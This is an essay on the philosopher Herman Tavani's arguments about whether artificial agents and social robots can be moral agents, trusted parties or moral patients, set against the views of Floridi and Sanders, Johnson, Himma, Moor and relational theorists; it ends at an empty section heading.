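# Herman Tavani on whether artificial agents can be moral agents or moral patients

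## The question and the positions Tavani starts from

Philosophers of technology disagree about what moral standing, if any, a computer program or a robot can have. One question is whether a machine can itself do right or wrong, as an adult human can, or only carries out what its makers and users decided. Another is whether people could ever owe a machine anything. Herman Tavani, a philosopher who works on computer ethics, has written about both questions since at least 2011. He leaves open whether a machine could become a full moral agent, but he argues that some social robots already qualify for a degree of moral consideration.

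He set out his view piecemeal, in these publications:

- a 2011 paper with Jeff Buechner on trust between people and groups of interacting software agents
- a review, also from 2011, of *Moral Machines*, in which Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen discuss how to build machines that make good moral decisions
- *Levels of trust in the context of machine ethics* (2015), in which he distinguishes four levels of trust that people can place in artificial agents
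- *Can Social Robots Qualify for Moral Consideration?* (2018), which contains his case about what people owe to robots
- *Ethics and Technology*, a textbook for students, now in its fifth edition.

In this literature, an artificial agent is a program or robot that can act, or carry out an act on a person's behalf. This standard is low enough that the philosopher Daniel Dennett would count even a thermostat as an agent. Whether an artificial agent can be a moral agent is more contentious.

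### Agents and patients

The philosopher of information Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders define moral agents and moral patients in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), and much of the debate uses their definitions. For them, a moral agent is anything that can in principle be a source of moral action, and a moral patient is anything that can in principle receive it. Most philosophers add that a moral agent has to answer for what it does.

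With that addition, a two-year-old child is a patient but not an agent. Adults wrong the child if they hit it or leave it hungry. The child can hurt people, but nobody holds it morally responsible, and it has no duties to its parents, though they have duties to it. Most people think of dogs in much the same way.

Kant and many Christian ethicists treat the classes of moral agents and moral patients as identical, so the beings that can act morally are exactly the ones that can be morally wronged. Animal and environmental ethicists made the class of patients larger than the class of agents. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders list three other possible relations between the classes but set them aside because each requires an agent that nobody could affect, something like Aristotle's God. They complain that philosophers spent decades enlarging the class of patients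 and did comparatively little work on the class of agents.

### Moral agency without a mind

Their own proposal enlarges the class of agents. An entity belongs there, they argue, if it has three features:

- **Interactivity:** the entity and its surroundings can act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its internal state without responding directly to something outside it.
- **Adaptability:** its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

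Whether something has these features depends on the observer's "level of abstraction", meaning the set of things the observer chooses to observe. A collector, a mechanic and an insurer describe the same car differently because they attend to different facts about it, and all three descriptions can be correct.

The choice of level can decide whether something is an agent at all. Floridi and Sanders illustrate this with Menace, a machine that the computer scientist Donald Michie made from matchboxes and beads to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it may face, and the coloured beads in each box stand for the legal moves. The operator draws a bead at random and plays that move. The operator removes the beads just played after a loss, doubles them after a draw, and quadruples them after a win. Menace stops losing after enough games. An observer who watches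 one game sees a machine that interacts and makes its own moves but does not learn. One who watches a whole tournament also sees it learn, and so sees an agent. A third, who can look inside the boxes, sees a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, and so does not see the machine as adaptable. Users of commercial software cannot read the code, so they are in the same position as the tournament observer, and Floridi and Sanders regard that level as the appropriate one for such software.

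For Floridi and Sanders, an agent is a moral agent if and only if it is capable of action that can cause moral good or evil. Suppose two agents look after hospital patients. Both take in new information, decide flexibly what to do and revise their procedures based on past treatments. One kills a patient and the other cures one. One is a human being and the other a machine, but nobody can tell which is which at the chosen level of abstraction. Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents.

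An obvious objection is that the description leaves out whatever makes the human a *moral* agent. They reply that if the missing item is a goal, one can add goals to the description and the machine will still fit it. If it is an intentional state, such as meaning to do something, observers have no guaranteed access to such states in anybody, human or not. If it is freedom, the machine could have acted differently had it chosen differently, and it could have chosen differently because it is informed and adaptive. The last reply is the weakest of the three because it treats a change of state in a machine as a choice, which a critic will deny.

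Floridi and Sanders concede much more to the objection from responsibility. They agree that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a piece of software, but they separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for an outcome if it is the source of that outcome and the outcome is morally good or bad. To be responsible, and so deserve praise or blame, it also needs the right intentional states. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother while doing his best to avoid both, so he is accountable for the evil but not responsible for it. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person is, from its own point of view, playing a game, yet Floridi and Sanders call it a moral agent. Machines can qualify in the same way. If a machine does harm, people can repair it, disconnect it from the network or delete it without a backup, much as societies correct, isolate or execute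 human offenders. Floridi calls the result "mind-less morality" in his later chapter *Artificial agents and their moral nature*.

Critics have challenged Floridi and Sanders's appeal to the level of abstraction. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* argues that some programs run on a control table they cannot modify, and that such a program is not a moral agent from the designer's point of view, so the designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. Floridi and Sanders already accept that Menace stops being an agent once the boxes are open, and that levels can be better or worse for a given purpose. They still need a reason why the user's level should settle a question about accountability when somebody else can see the code, and the Menace example does not provide one.

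### Intention, freedom and consciousness

Deborah Johnson, another philosopher of computing, thinks that this whole family of levels is the wrong place to look. Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), measures computers against a standard account of human action with five conditions:

1. The agent has internal mental states, namely beliefs, desires and an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
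3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The outward event has an effect.
5. The effect falls on a patient, someone whom it can help or harm.

Johnson allows that computers plausibly meet the last four conditions. A program changes its internal state, something happens on a screen or in another machine, and a person may suffer as a result. But she argues that computers fail the first condition. Even if we described a computer's states as mental, it would have no intending to act, because an intending to act comes from freedom. Johnson imagines John and Jack, who have identical beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. John picks up a gun and shoots her, while Jack, who also has a gun at hand, does not. Only John formed an intending to act, and the difference lies in his free choice.

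To the objection that neural networks can also be non-deterministic, Johnson replies that we cannot know whether their indeterminacy resembles ours in the respect that matters to morality. Taken alone, this reply supports only suspending judgement, but she concludes that computers are not independent moral agents and never can be. That much stronger conclusion has to rest on her account of artifacts as things people always design and deploy for their own purposes.

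On that account, a computer is still far from morally neutral. It has a kind of intentionality, in that its designer has set it up to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. Suppose a child steps on a landmine years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it went off. Johnson extends the point to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them and learns better techniques as it goes. She thinks the learning makes no difference, because the program learns the way people programmed it to. Designer, artifact and user act together, and moral evaluation should cover all three. Computers are therefore "moral entities", components of human moral action, but not moral agents.

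Fabio Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, replies to this position and to the version that Johnson later developed with Merel Noorman. Johnson and Noorman distinguish autonomy in the engineer's sense, operating without human control, from autonomy in the moral sense, choosing freely how to act, which they reserve for humans. A traffic light and a police officer may both direct traffic, but they are not morally interchangeable. Tollon objects that the moral sense brings the free will debate into the discussion unnecessarily. Philosophers would have to settle whether humans have free will before anyone could apply the test to machines, and they show no sign of doing so. Tollon also doubts that the engineer's sense describes how developers actually build these systems. The free will objection targets the weakest point in Johnson's position, since she herself calls the non-deterministic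 side of human action "somewhat mysterious". It removes one reason for being sure that no machine could be a moral agent, though it does not show that any machine is one.

Kenneth Himma, who edited a handbook of information and computer ethics with Tavani, reaches a similar conclusion about present machines by a different argument. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009), he begins with agency, the capacity to perform acts. People and dogs have this capacity, but a tree does not, because growing leaves is not an act. A moral agent is also accountable for its behaviour under moral standards, and Himma takes this to be part of what the term means. He holds that two capacities are each necessary for moral agency and together sufficient.

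One condition is free choice, which requires at least that the agent itself directly causes its behaviour. If A injects B with a drug that puts B into an irresistible rage, B has not chosen the resulting behaviour. The other condition is knowledge of right and wrong. Himma breaks this down into understanding concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", understanding basic principles, recognising the facts that make a principle relevant, and being able to apply it correctly in clear cases. An agent that knows the rule against murder should be able to work out that the rule forbids setting fire to a person.

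Neither capacity is defined in terms of consciousness, but Himma thinks it reasonable to hold that both presuppose it. He argues that praise and punishment make sense only as responses to a being that can feel something like pride or shame, so it would be irrational to censure a thing that feels nothing, however good its computations. He has no objection to a manufactured moral agent, provided that it is conscious. His argument about shame is persuasive when applied to blame. It is less clear that it applies to the abilities on his list, since it seems a machine might sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones without feeling anything.

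### Grades of ethical agent

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, addresses that point. He published a scheme of four kinds of ethical agent in 2006, then restated and defended it in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007).

| Kind of agent | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | Its actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them | Robotic camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduce the use of enslaved boys as riders |
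| Implicit ethical agent | It has ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design | A cash machine that has to pay out the right amount |
| Explicit ethical agent | It identifies ethical information and works out what to do, including when principles conflict | The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act |
| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human |

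Moor had to take his examples of explicit agents from fiction, and he called such agents futuristic. He proposed testing real ones by asking them to justify their decisions and comparing their answers with those of good human judges. Chatbots now produce such justifications on request, so explicit agents are less remote than they were in 2007.

Moor says an explicit ethical agent acts *from* ethics, not merely according to it, and he sees no reason why it must be conscious to do so. A chess program can play chess without being conscious, as long as it receives the right information and processes it well. He suggests that free will seems to matter largely because humans have to overcome temptation, whereas engineers could build a robot without temptation and fix it if it malfunctions. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, his version for general readers, he imagines such a robot distributing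 aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, more competently and fairly than the people in charge did.

The chess analogy works for competence, because the rules of chess fix what counts as a good move and we can judge a program's play without asking whether it deserves credit. Moor claims no more than this for the analogy. He still treats consciousness and free will as marks of a full ethical agent, but he thinks we can do robot ethics without settling the speculative question of whether a robot could ever become one.

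### The premise on which they part

Floridi and Sanders, Himma, Johnson and Moor all accept that machines bring about moral good and harm. They disagree about whether a moral agent must also be fit to be held responsible for its conduct. Floridi and Sanders reject that requirement, so they can call a machine a moral agent without implying anything about its mind. Himma includes it in the definition of a moral agent and concludes that a moral agent must be conscious. Johnson also accepts the requirement but thinks it calls for freedom. She rules machines out permanently, whereas Himma would wait to see whether a machine is conscious. Moor applies the full set of human conditions only at the top of his scale and holds that robots can do a good deal of ethical work at the lower levels.

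The disagreement is partly over terminology. Johnson's "moral entity" is nearly the same as Floridi and Sanders's "accountable" agent, a machine that does harm but does not deserve blame. The practical disagreement is over whether to focus on the program or the people behind it when something goes wrong. Floridi and Sanders point out that teams write software, often from ready-made components of uncertain origin, and that programs interact in ways nobody foresaw. They doubt that one can always find a human to hold accountable, so they would deal with the artificial agent directly. Johnson argues from the same facts that designers and users take a risk when they release a program whose behavior they cannot predict, and that treating the program as an independent agent means overlooking the people who took that risk.

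## Tavani on moral agency, autonomy and responsibility

Tavani does not fully agree with any of these authors. In his 2018 paper on social robots, he starts from artificial agents in general, narrows the class step by step, and stops before reaching moral agents.

The widest class of agents includes even thermostats. A *rational* agent can decide whether to act and, when it has several options, which act to perform. A thermostat presumably isn't rational, since it has one fixed response to each temperature. Some rational agents are also *autonomous*. Tavani takes it as generally agreed that a moral agent needs at least some autonomy in making decisions, but he never says that autonomy is sufficient for moral agency.

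### Functional autonomy

Floridi and Sanders think that some artificial agents are autonomous without qualification, because they have some control over their own states and actions and don't need another agent to intervene. Tavani makes the weaker claim that some artificial agents are autonomous in a functional sense.

He does not argue for this in 2018 but refers back to earlier work, including a chapter on autonomy and trust that he wrote with Jeff Buechner, a philosopher at Rutgers University. Lloyd Carr, a colleague of Tavani's at Rivier University, restates the chapter's concept of autonomy in *Trust: an analysis of some aspects*. An autonomous agent has three marks:

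- It acts on its own, without direct human control.
- Its actions serve some end or suit its environment.
- People control it mostly through some form of education, such as training or persuasion.

A bank's fraud-checking program plausibly has all three marks of functional autonomy. It approves or blocks a payment without waiting for an employee, its decisions serve to prevent theft, and its behaviour changes when the bank retrains it on new cases. A guide dog has all three too. Consciousness and free will are not among the marks, so functional autonomy is close to what Johnson and Noorman call autonomy in the engineer's sense.

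If a moral agent needs only "some degree" of autonomy, the fraud-checking program already has enough, though Tavani does not draw this conclusion. Something else must keep the program from being a moral agent, and he does not say what. He reports that others have proposed freedom, consciousness and intentionality, but he does not adopt any of them. So although he is open-minded about future machines, he gives no test for whether one is a moral agent.

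### His verdicts on the other authors

Tavani's position on agency barely changed between 2011 and 2018. In a note to their 2011 paper on trust, he and Buechner describe the dispute over whether artificial agents can be moral agents and decline to settle it. They agree with Moor that artificial agents can have an ethical impact on at least four levels, and they think this holds even if none of these agents is a full moral agent or can be held morally accountable. In 2018 Tavani again leaves open whether some robots might one day become moral agents.

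His summaries of the others did change. According to the 2011 note, Johnson excludes computers because they lack intentionality. According to the 2018 paper, she excludes them because they lack freedom. The later version is more accurate. Johnson grants computers the kind of intentionality that designers build into them, but she argues that they have no intending to act because they are not free. One could defend the 2011 wording as shorthand for this missing intending to act, but read literally, it denies computers the intentionality that Johnson grants them.

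Buechner and Tavani's 2011 summary of Himma is better than Tavani's 2018 one. In 2011 they say that, for Himma, an artificial agent would have to show that it has a range of properties, including consciousness. In 2018 Tavani lists Himma among those who argue that artificial agents *cannot* be moral agents because they lack consciousness and intentionality. But Himma rules out only machines that are not conscious, so his view is much closer to Tavani's own than the 2018 summary suggests.

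Tavani also says that Moor's four kinds of agent exhibit four levels of autonomy, but Moor does not sort them by autonomy. In *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, Moor (2006) distinguishes the lower three by whether ethics enters through the machine's effects, its design or its own reasoning. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in their *Introduction* to a collection on machine ethics, likewise describe the scheme as a set of ways to ascribe values to machines.

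Ranking machines by autonomy alone would produce a different order from Moor's levels. Moor classes both the autopilot and the cash machine as implicit ethical agents, and Tavani repeats this classification of the autopilot in his 2011 review of *Moral Machines*. But an autopilot can fly a plane for hours without anyone touching the controls, while a cash machine does little except what the customer keys in. Autonomy and Moor's levels do go together to some extent at the higher levels, since a machine that reasons from principles needs room to make its own decisions.

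Tavani criticizes Wallach and Allen on different grounds. In *Moral Machines*, they credit a machine with "functional morality" once it combines a certain level of autonomy with a certain level of sensitivity to ethical considerations. They think that asking whether such a machine is a genuine moral agent distracts from designing machines that behave well in morally charged situations. Tavani considers the question philosophically important and thinks that Moor at least supplies criteria for answering it.

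This is a fair description of the book but less convincing as a criticism, because Moor also thought robot ethics could proceed without an answer, and Tavani himself proceeds without one. Tavani arguably needs an answer more than Wallach and Allen do, because his theory of trust has responsibility as one of its conditions, whereas an engineer can improve a program's decisions without asking whether the program is to blame for the bad ones.

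### The Buechner–Tavani model of trust

Buechner and Tavani begin with an account of trust that the philosopher Richard Holton took from P. F. Strawson's work on resentment. Strawson distinguished two attitudes we can have towards people. We can treat them as participants in a relationship, who are responsible to us and whom we can resent or thank, or we can view them objectively, as things to describe and predict. Holton thinks trust involves the participant attitude. We feel betrayed when someone we trust lets us down, but only disappointed when a machine does.

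So machines are the model's starting example of what we do not trust. Buechner and Tavani concede that the model is difficult to extend to artificial agents, and they use ideas from the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker to help.

Their model sets five conditions for A to trust B. Suppose a woman pays a shop £40 online. One program passes her request to the bank, and another checks it for fraud.

| Condition | The online payment |
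|---|---|
| A has a normative expectation that B will do something | She holds that the software should take £40 once and send it to the shop |
| B is responsible for doing it | The software is responsible for handling the payment properly |
| A has a disposition to expect that B will do it responsibly | She expects the same whenever she pays, without thinking it through each time |
| A's expectation can be mistaken | The software may charge her twice |
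| Once the other conditions hold, A develops a disposition to trust B | She carries on paying this way |

The important term is "normative expectation", which Buechner (2013) distinguishes from prediction in *Trust and Ecological Rationality in a Computing Context*, arguing that neither implies the other. A shopkeeper can predict that a known thief will steal again without thinking he should. A mother can expect her son home by ten, in the sense that he owes it to her, while being fairly sure he will be late. If he is late without an excuse, she is entitled to resent it.

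Buechner adds that the trusted party has to deal with whatever goes wrong. If the connection drops halfway through the payment, the customer relies on the software to finish or cancel the transaction and not to charge her twice. She could not list every such mishap in advance, and Buechner thinks that sparing people this work is a necessary feature of trust. But nobody can hold a trusted party responsible for something beyond its capacities.

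Walker's idea of *default trust* applies here because the customer has probably never heard of either program. Passengers on an underground platform do not know each other, but each expects the others to leave enough room and not to endanger anyone. The underground is a "zone" of default trust, a setting in which people know what is normal and what they may expect of strangers. Default trust becomes *diffuse* when people direct it at an institution. A passenger who gets dismal service from an airline may resent the airline without resenting any particular employee. Buechner and Tavani think internet payments work in much the same way, where the strangers include software.

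Carr (2014), in *Trust – distinguishing forms, kinds, and degrees*, objects that many people live with poverty, prejudice or violence, so distrust may be their default. That limits how many zones the model covers but does not show that there are none. Carr also argues that a default needs no justification, whereas Buechner and Tavani justify default trust as an appropriate response to a safe environment. But a general presumption, such as the presumption of innocence, can be justified even if nobody has to justify each use of it.

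His remaining objection is that a thoughtless, involuntary state cannot contain a normative expectation. This seems wrong, because people on a platform rarely think about whether a stranger will push them but would still be outraged if one did.

### Levels of trust

In his 2015 article, Tavani uses this model to argue that people can have trust relationships with artificial agents, and then uses Moor's four kinds of ethical agent to separate four levels of trust. The levels reflect three variables:

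- how autonomous the artificial agent is
- how much the person who trusts it stands to lose
- what kind of interaction they have. Carr, who worked from Tavani's manuscript, describes this as a matter of how directly or indirectly the person deals with the agent.

The online customer risks £40 and deals with the fraud-checking program only indirectly. If she herself instructed a program to manage her savings, she would be dealing with it directly and would have far more to lose. It makes sense to treat these as different levels of trust because they differ in how directly she deals with the program and how much she risks.

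It is less clear that Moor's categories can mark the levels. The autopilot and the cash machine belong to the same category, but the autopilot has much more autonomy and passengers' lives depend on it, so Tavani's variables should place the two far apart. His reading of Moor causes trouble here, because the categories and the variables would match only if Moor had ranked agents by autonomy.

These may not be levels of *trust* at all. In his earlier analysis, Carr imagines a penniless patient whose treatment depends on IBM's Watson computer winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The patient's only good evidence about Watson is its past performance. One can reasonably trust a friend to do something she has never done before, because one knows her character or knows that she cares. Carr can find no equivalent evidence for an untested machine, so he would call trust in it blind. He concludes that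 when the stakes are high, a machine's trustworthiness consists of high dependability and high autonomy, and that trusting the machine is then essentially the same as relying on it.

If Carr is right, Tavani's levels measure how heavily people rely on machines. That would still be useful to know, but would not answer Holton's point about betrayal.

### Whether software can be responsible

The model requires the trusted party to be responsible for what it does. Yet in the 2011 note Buechner and Tavani allow that we may be unable to attribute moral accountability to artificial agents. If responsibility and accountability mean the same thing, the payment software fails the second condition, and under the model the customer does not trust it.

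Default trust explains how the customer can expect good conduct from programs she has never heard of, but it does not make those programs responsible. If her money disappears, she will resent the bank, just as the passenger resents the airline, and the bank owes her an explanation.

It is also unclear how her trust gets from the bank to the program. Carr points out that it would be a fallacy to infer that she trusts the program because she trusts the whole zone it belongs to. Trust does not pass along a chain either. I can trust my doctor, who trusts a certain laboratory, without trusting the laboratory myself. Carr suggests that in this model trust spreads through the ease and safety people feel in the zone, but the second condition concerns the software, not the customer's feelings.

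A thinner sense of responsibility works better for programs. One could say that a program is responsible for a task if somebody has assigned it the task and it is able to do it. The fraud-checking program is then responsible for catching stolen cards, but not for a kind of fraud it cannot detect. Floridi and Sanders's "accountability" is a similar idea, and the information systems scholar Bernd Stahl has proposed a similar "quasi-responsibility" for computers that does not depend on their being persons or agents.

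This reading also fits the experiment that Buechner and Tavani discuss in 2011. Barbara Grosz and colleagues had software agents commit to joint work and then gave them outside job offers. The researchers varied one or two factors at a time, such as the number of offers or the role of an agent's reputation, to see how each affected the system. Buechner and Tavani use the results to learn about commitment and trust but leave aside whether the simulated intentions are authentic.

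This weaker sense removes the contradiction, but it also leaves a weaker form of trust. Resentment makes sense only towards someone who can answer for a failure, and the program cannot. The customer can still believe that the software *should* charge her only once, and resent the bank if it doesn't. This reasonably describes how people use online payments, but it is not quite what Tavani wanted, because the party she trusts in the full sense is the bank.

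Other authors would settle the matter by changing the definition of trust or by excluding machines. Donati (2024), in *Human-AI interactions*, quotes the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo, who writes of trusting digital technologies by delegating important tasks to them and not supervising them. The payment software easily meets that standard, which does not mention responsibility. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026), in *Limits of Autonomy*, describes responsibility as something that the moral agents of a society assign to each other to uphold it. She thinks that both responsibility and trust imply a relationship between peers, which people cannot have with a payment program.

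### Buechner's revision

Buechner (2020), in *A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust*, makes the stronger claim that artificial agents in a default zone can be responsible for what people normatively expect of them. He considers the objection that we expect dough to rise but do not expect it *of* the dough, and that the same is true of software. He answers that trust diffuses to the software in a default zone, but he leaves the details to another paper, so he restates the disputed claim without defending it.

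Two new conditions add self-trust by requiring A to meet the original five with respect to herself. Buechner argues that she has to use her own judgement to decide whether somebody else deserves her trust, so she cannot reasonably trust anybody if her judgement is not worth trusting. In the payment example, these conditions apply to the customer, who is doing the trusting, not to the software.

But Buechner also requires an artificial agent to have explicit knowledge of some model of trust, although people can trust each other without it. He conjectures that the agent could take part in trust relationships without a lasting self, as long as it has the *concept* of one and can reason with it. An ordinary fraud-checking program has neither the knowledge nor the concept. A language model can discuss trust and the self, but that does not make it answerable for a missing payment.

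The lasting self matters to Buechner because he thinks trust is incompatible with Derek Parfit's view of personal identity. For Parfit, a person's survival over time consists only in psychological links, such as overlapping memories. Buechner objects that people who believe this may regard their future selves as strangers, and so cannot count on those selves to keep a commitment. He sees a similar problem for software. If engineers repair a network that has broken down, on Parfit's view it may be a matter of convention which program is which. Buechner denies that anyone can justifiably have normative expectations of a program whose identity is conventional.

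His own example of the airline counts against this. Law and convention largely determine whether an airline is still the same company after a merger, but its passengers continue to expect decent service from it.

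## Why Tavani thinks a robot can be a moral patient without being a moral agent

Tavani's work on trust concerns what people can expect of machines, but in 2018 he turned to what people might owe them. On this question he takes a firmer position, arguing that some social robots can be moral patients whether or not any robot ever becomes a moral agent. Before making the case, he narrows the question to one kind of robot, frames it in terms of moral consideration instead of rights, and rejects the two best-known accounts of moral status.

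### Which robots he means

There is no agreed definition of a robot. Tavani considers defining it as a machine in the world that senses, thinks and acts, but this leaves open what "thinks" means for a machine. He narrows the class of machines he will discuss instead of offering a better definition. He leaves out software agents, although Wallach and Allen count them as robots. He also leaves out remote-controlled robots, because they function mainly as tools, and industrial robots and many service robots, because they have no social role.

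This leaves social robots. Tavani borrows his definition of them from Kate Darling, who writes on the ethics and law of robots. A social robot has a body and some autonomy, and it communicates and interacts with people socially. Early examples include Aibo, a robotic dog, and Paro, a robotic baby seal. Darling concedes that Paro, like a toaster, is a device that performs a function, but its designers wanted it to be a companion, and people respond to its lifelike behaviour with feelings they don't have for toasters.

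The restriction keeps the subject manageable, but it doesn't fit the argument that follows, which appeals to sentience. If a welding robot could suffer, it would have at least as good a claim to consideration as Paro, even though nobody built it for company. The same goes for a program with no body. Tavani gives no reason why a moral patient must have a body. He says only that he is leaving software out for now, and he allows that other artefacts might qualify on other grounds.

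In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a ban on cruelty to its Claude language models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) describes the ban as limited to extreme cases. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026), it prompted a debate over whether people should treat software like a person. Tavani's argument is about robots, so it neither supports nor rules out the view that Claude, which is software, is a moral patient.

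### Moral consideration instead of rights

People who argue about robot rights may have moral, legal or civil rights in mind. When Saudi Arabia made a humanoid robot called Sophia a citizen in October 2017, it arguably gave Sophia some legal rights, but that does not tell us whether anyone could wrong Sophia. Philosophers also disagree about what rights are and where they come from. Tavani thinks we can avoid these problems by asking whether robots deserve moral consideration. He gives three reasons:

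- **It comes in degrees.** We either grant an entity a particular right or we don't, but we can give it more or less consideration.
- **It turns attention to people.** Talk of rights makes us ask whether the entity has the right characteristics. Talk of consideration often makes us ask how we feel about it, as we do with animals.
- **It provokes less resistance.** Some people, including many conservative lawmakers, hear "rights" as "entitlements". They may still be willing to discuss moral consideration.

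Tavani presents these as pragmatic advantages. The point about degrees is useful because it lets him say that we owe a robot something without owing it what we owe a child. But rights also allow some of these distinctions, since a legislature can protect dogs from cruelty without letting them own property. Tavani also doesn't say what the lowest degree of consideration requires, such as whether someone who owns a Paro may hit it or throw it away when it breaks.

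Tavani's point about attention is harder to reconcile with the rest of the paper. If a robot deserves consideration because of how people feel about it, he has already accepted something close to the relational account, which he later rejects. He may mean only that people tend to consult their feelings when they use this vocabulary, but then he is describing a habit that may mislead them.

### His objections to the property account

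On the property account, a robot's moral status depends on whether it has a property such as consciousness, rationality or sentience. Tavani objects that the account's defenders can't agree on which property matters. Even if they could, they would have trouble showing that a robot has it, since philosophers have found it hard to show even that other people have minds. He also asks what happens when someone loses the property. A comatose patient may have no conscious thoughts, but it would be alarming if the patient lost their moral rights as a result.

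Relational theorists make similar objections. In *Do zombie robots have rights?*, Coeckelbergh asks how we can know that an entity has a given mental property. He also compares the problem of consistency to the "argument from marginal cases" in animal ethics, which holds that any mental capacity demanding enough to exclude animals will also exclude some humans.

The disagreement over which property matters is narrower than Tavani suggests. Köhler (2023), in *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, points out that the prominent views differ over whether moral status depends on consciousness, preferences or higher thought, but agree that it requires some capacity for mental states. A robot with no mind would therefore lack moral status under all of them.

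Köhler's wording of this shared view also suggests a reply about comatose patients. An entity qualifies if it has the capacity itself *or belongs to a kind that has it*, so comatose patients could qualify because they are human. Tavani doesn't discuss this reply, and one can ask why a patient should qualify because of what other humans can do.

The problem of detection is more serious, because other people have brains like ours and behave like us, while a robot may share only the behaviour. But Tavani can't rely much on this point, because he accepts that animals feel pain without asking for proof.

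### His objections to the relational account

Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel are the main defenders of the relational account. They think a robot's moral standing depends on how it appears to people who deal with it socially and whether it behaves as if it had a mind, so we need not look inside it. In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025) still object to the traditional practice of basing moral standing on properties such as rationality, sentience and species membership.

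Tavani's own objection comes from his work on trust. Coeckelbergh says that people trust robots that appear trustworthy. But people also trust software networks that have no physical appearance, so at least one important relationship between people and machines does not depend on how the machine looks. Tavani wants relational theorists to specify which relationships do depend on appearance.

The request is fair, but it is weak as an objection. A payment system can appear trustworthy by processing payments correctly for years, and Coeckelbergh doesn't have to mean appearance in any more physical sense. Moral consideration might also depend on appearance even if trust did not.

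Tavani also reports Anne Gerdes's worry, in *The issue of moral consideration in robot ethics*, that the relational approach may turn "as if" into "if". Suppose a lonely man treats his companion robot as if it cared about him. After some years he no longer notices the "as if", and he starts to find his friends demanding by comparison. Gerdes fears that people like him will lose sight of what matters between human beings. That could well happen, but a bad *consequence* of treating robots as moral patients doesn't show that they aren't moral patients.

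Kęstutis Mosakas raises a stronger objection. Coeckelbergh suggests that we compare how people relate to pigs in the meat industry with how they relate to pets, instead of asking what kind of animal a pig is. Mosakas replies that these are just facts about what people do, such as keeping some animals as pets and hunting others for fun, and that we need something further to judge which of these relationships is acceptable.

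Tavani concludes that neither account is adequate. He agrees with Gerdes that if one account fails, it does not follow that the other is correct, since there may be alternatives to both.

### The analogy with animals

His alternative starts from the distinction between agents and patients. The argument has three steps:

1. An entity can be a moral patient without being a moral agent, as young children and pets are.
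2. One reason animals are moral patients is that they can feel pain and suffer, whatever their powers of reasoning.
3. So if a social robot can exhibit sentience of some kind, it could be a moral patient too.

The first step is sound, and it rebuts the claim that we can't owe a robot anything because it can't be held responsible. But it doesn't show that we do owe a robot anything. A toaster isn't a moral agent either, and nobody thinks that is a reason to treat it well. The case for counting a robot as a moral patient therefore depends on sentience.

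Tavani's example is David, the robot boy in Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. David has a body and interacts with people socially, so he meets Darling's definition. He also behaves as if he has emotions and feels pain. The woman who has taken him in as a son abandons him in a forest while he begs her not to. If David is a moral patient, she wrongs him. If he isn't, she might still be acting badly, for example by making herself more callous, but she doesn't wrong him. Either way, David need not have any obligations to her.

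Viewers easily feel that she wrongs David, perhaps partly because a human child plays him and they see a real boy's face and hear his voice. They might feel less sure if a machine with a plastic head said the same words.

Tavani concludes only that it would be reasonable to consider whether the analogy with animals extends to robots like David. This is weaker than the paper's thesis that some social robots do qualify as moral patients, and David is fictional. Tavani relies on a further argument, drawn from Hans Jonas, to support the thesis.

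### Being sentient and appearing sentient

The word "exhibit" in the third step is ambiguous. A dog that exhibits pain is normally in pain, but a robot might show the same signs without feeling anything. Tavani begins with animals' *ability* to feel pain but then asks about a robot that *appears* to exhibit sentience, "even if 'artificial sentience'", a term he doesn't define. He has rejected both the property account and the relational account, so he needs a criterion that depends on neither, and it is hard to find one here.

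If David has to feel pain, Tavani's account is a property account based on sentience. He would then have to explain why sentience matters more than the other candidate properties and how anyone could detect it in a robot. If David only has to *appear* to feel pain, the account is relational, and Gerdes's worry about "as if" applies to Tavani too. A manufacturer could also make a toy a moral patient by programming it to whimper, then remove that status with a software update.

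A more charitable reading is that Tavani treats David's behaviour as evidence that he is sentient, as people already do with dogs. But on this reading David is a moral patient because he is sentient, so Tavani has returned to the property account and added a behavioural test for sentience.

Köhler gives a good reason to prefer this reading. He includes Tavani among authors whose views could be read as granting robots moral status without first settling whether they have minds. But he directs his detailed criticism at others, chiefly John Danaher, who thinks that if a robot performs roughly like a being with moral status, we should give it the same status.

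Köhler asks us to imagine a "Blockhead twin", a creature that behaves just like a particular human because a chip inside it lists every input the human could receive, along with the right output. If a boulder were about to crush both and you could save only one, you should clearly save the human. Köhler thinks the best explanation for this is that the twin has no mind. Likewise, if the woman in the forest learned that a list like this produced all of David's pleading, she would have much less reason to think she was wronging him.

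"Artificial sentience" might instead mean states that play the role of pain inside the robot, much as functional autonomy plays part of the role of human autonomy. David would then need the right internal organisation, which the Blockhead twin lacks. Danaher similarly counts the brain's internal operations as behaviour.

Köhler tests this with another case, in which each person on Earth acts as a single neuron, phoning others according to a set of instructions, and the whole network controls a robot body. People who think this system has no mind will readily shut it down to save a human life, while those who become convinced that it has a mind will face a dilemma. Their view of its moral status follows their view of whether it has a mind. So this version of Tavani's criterion would commit him to a disputed theory of what minds are.

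### The consciousness criterion

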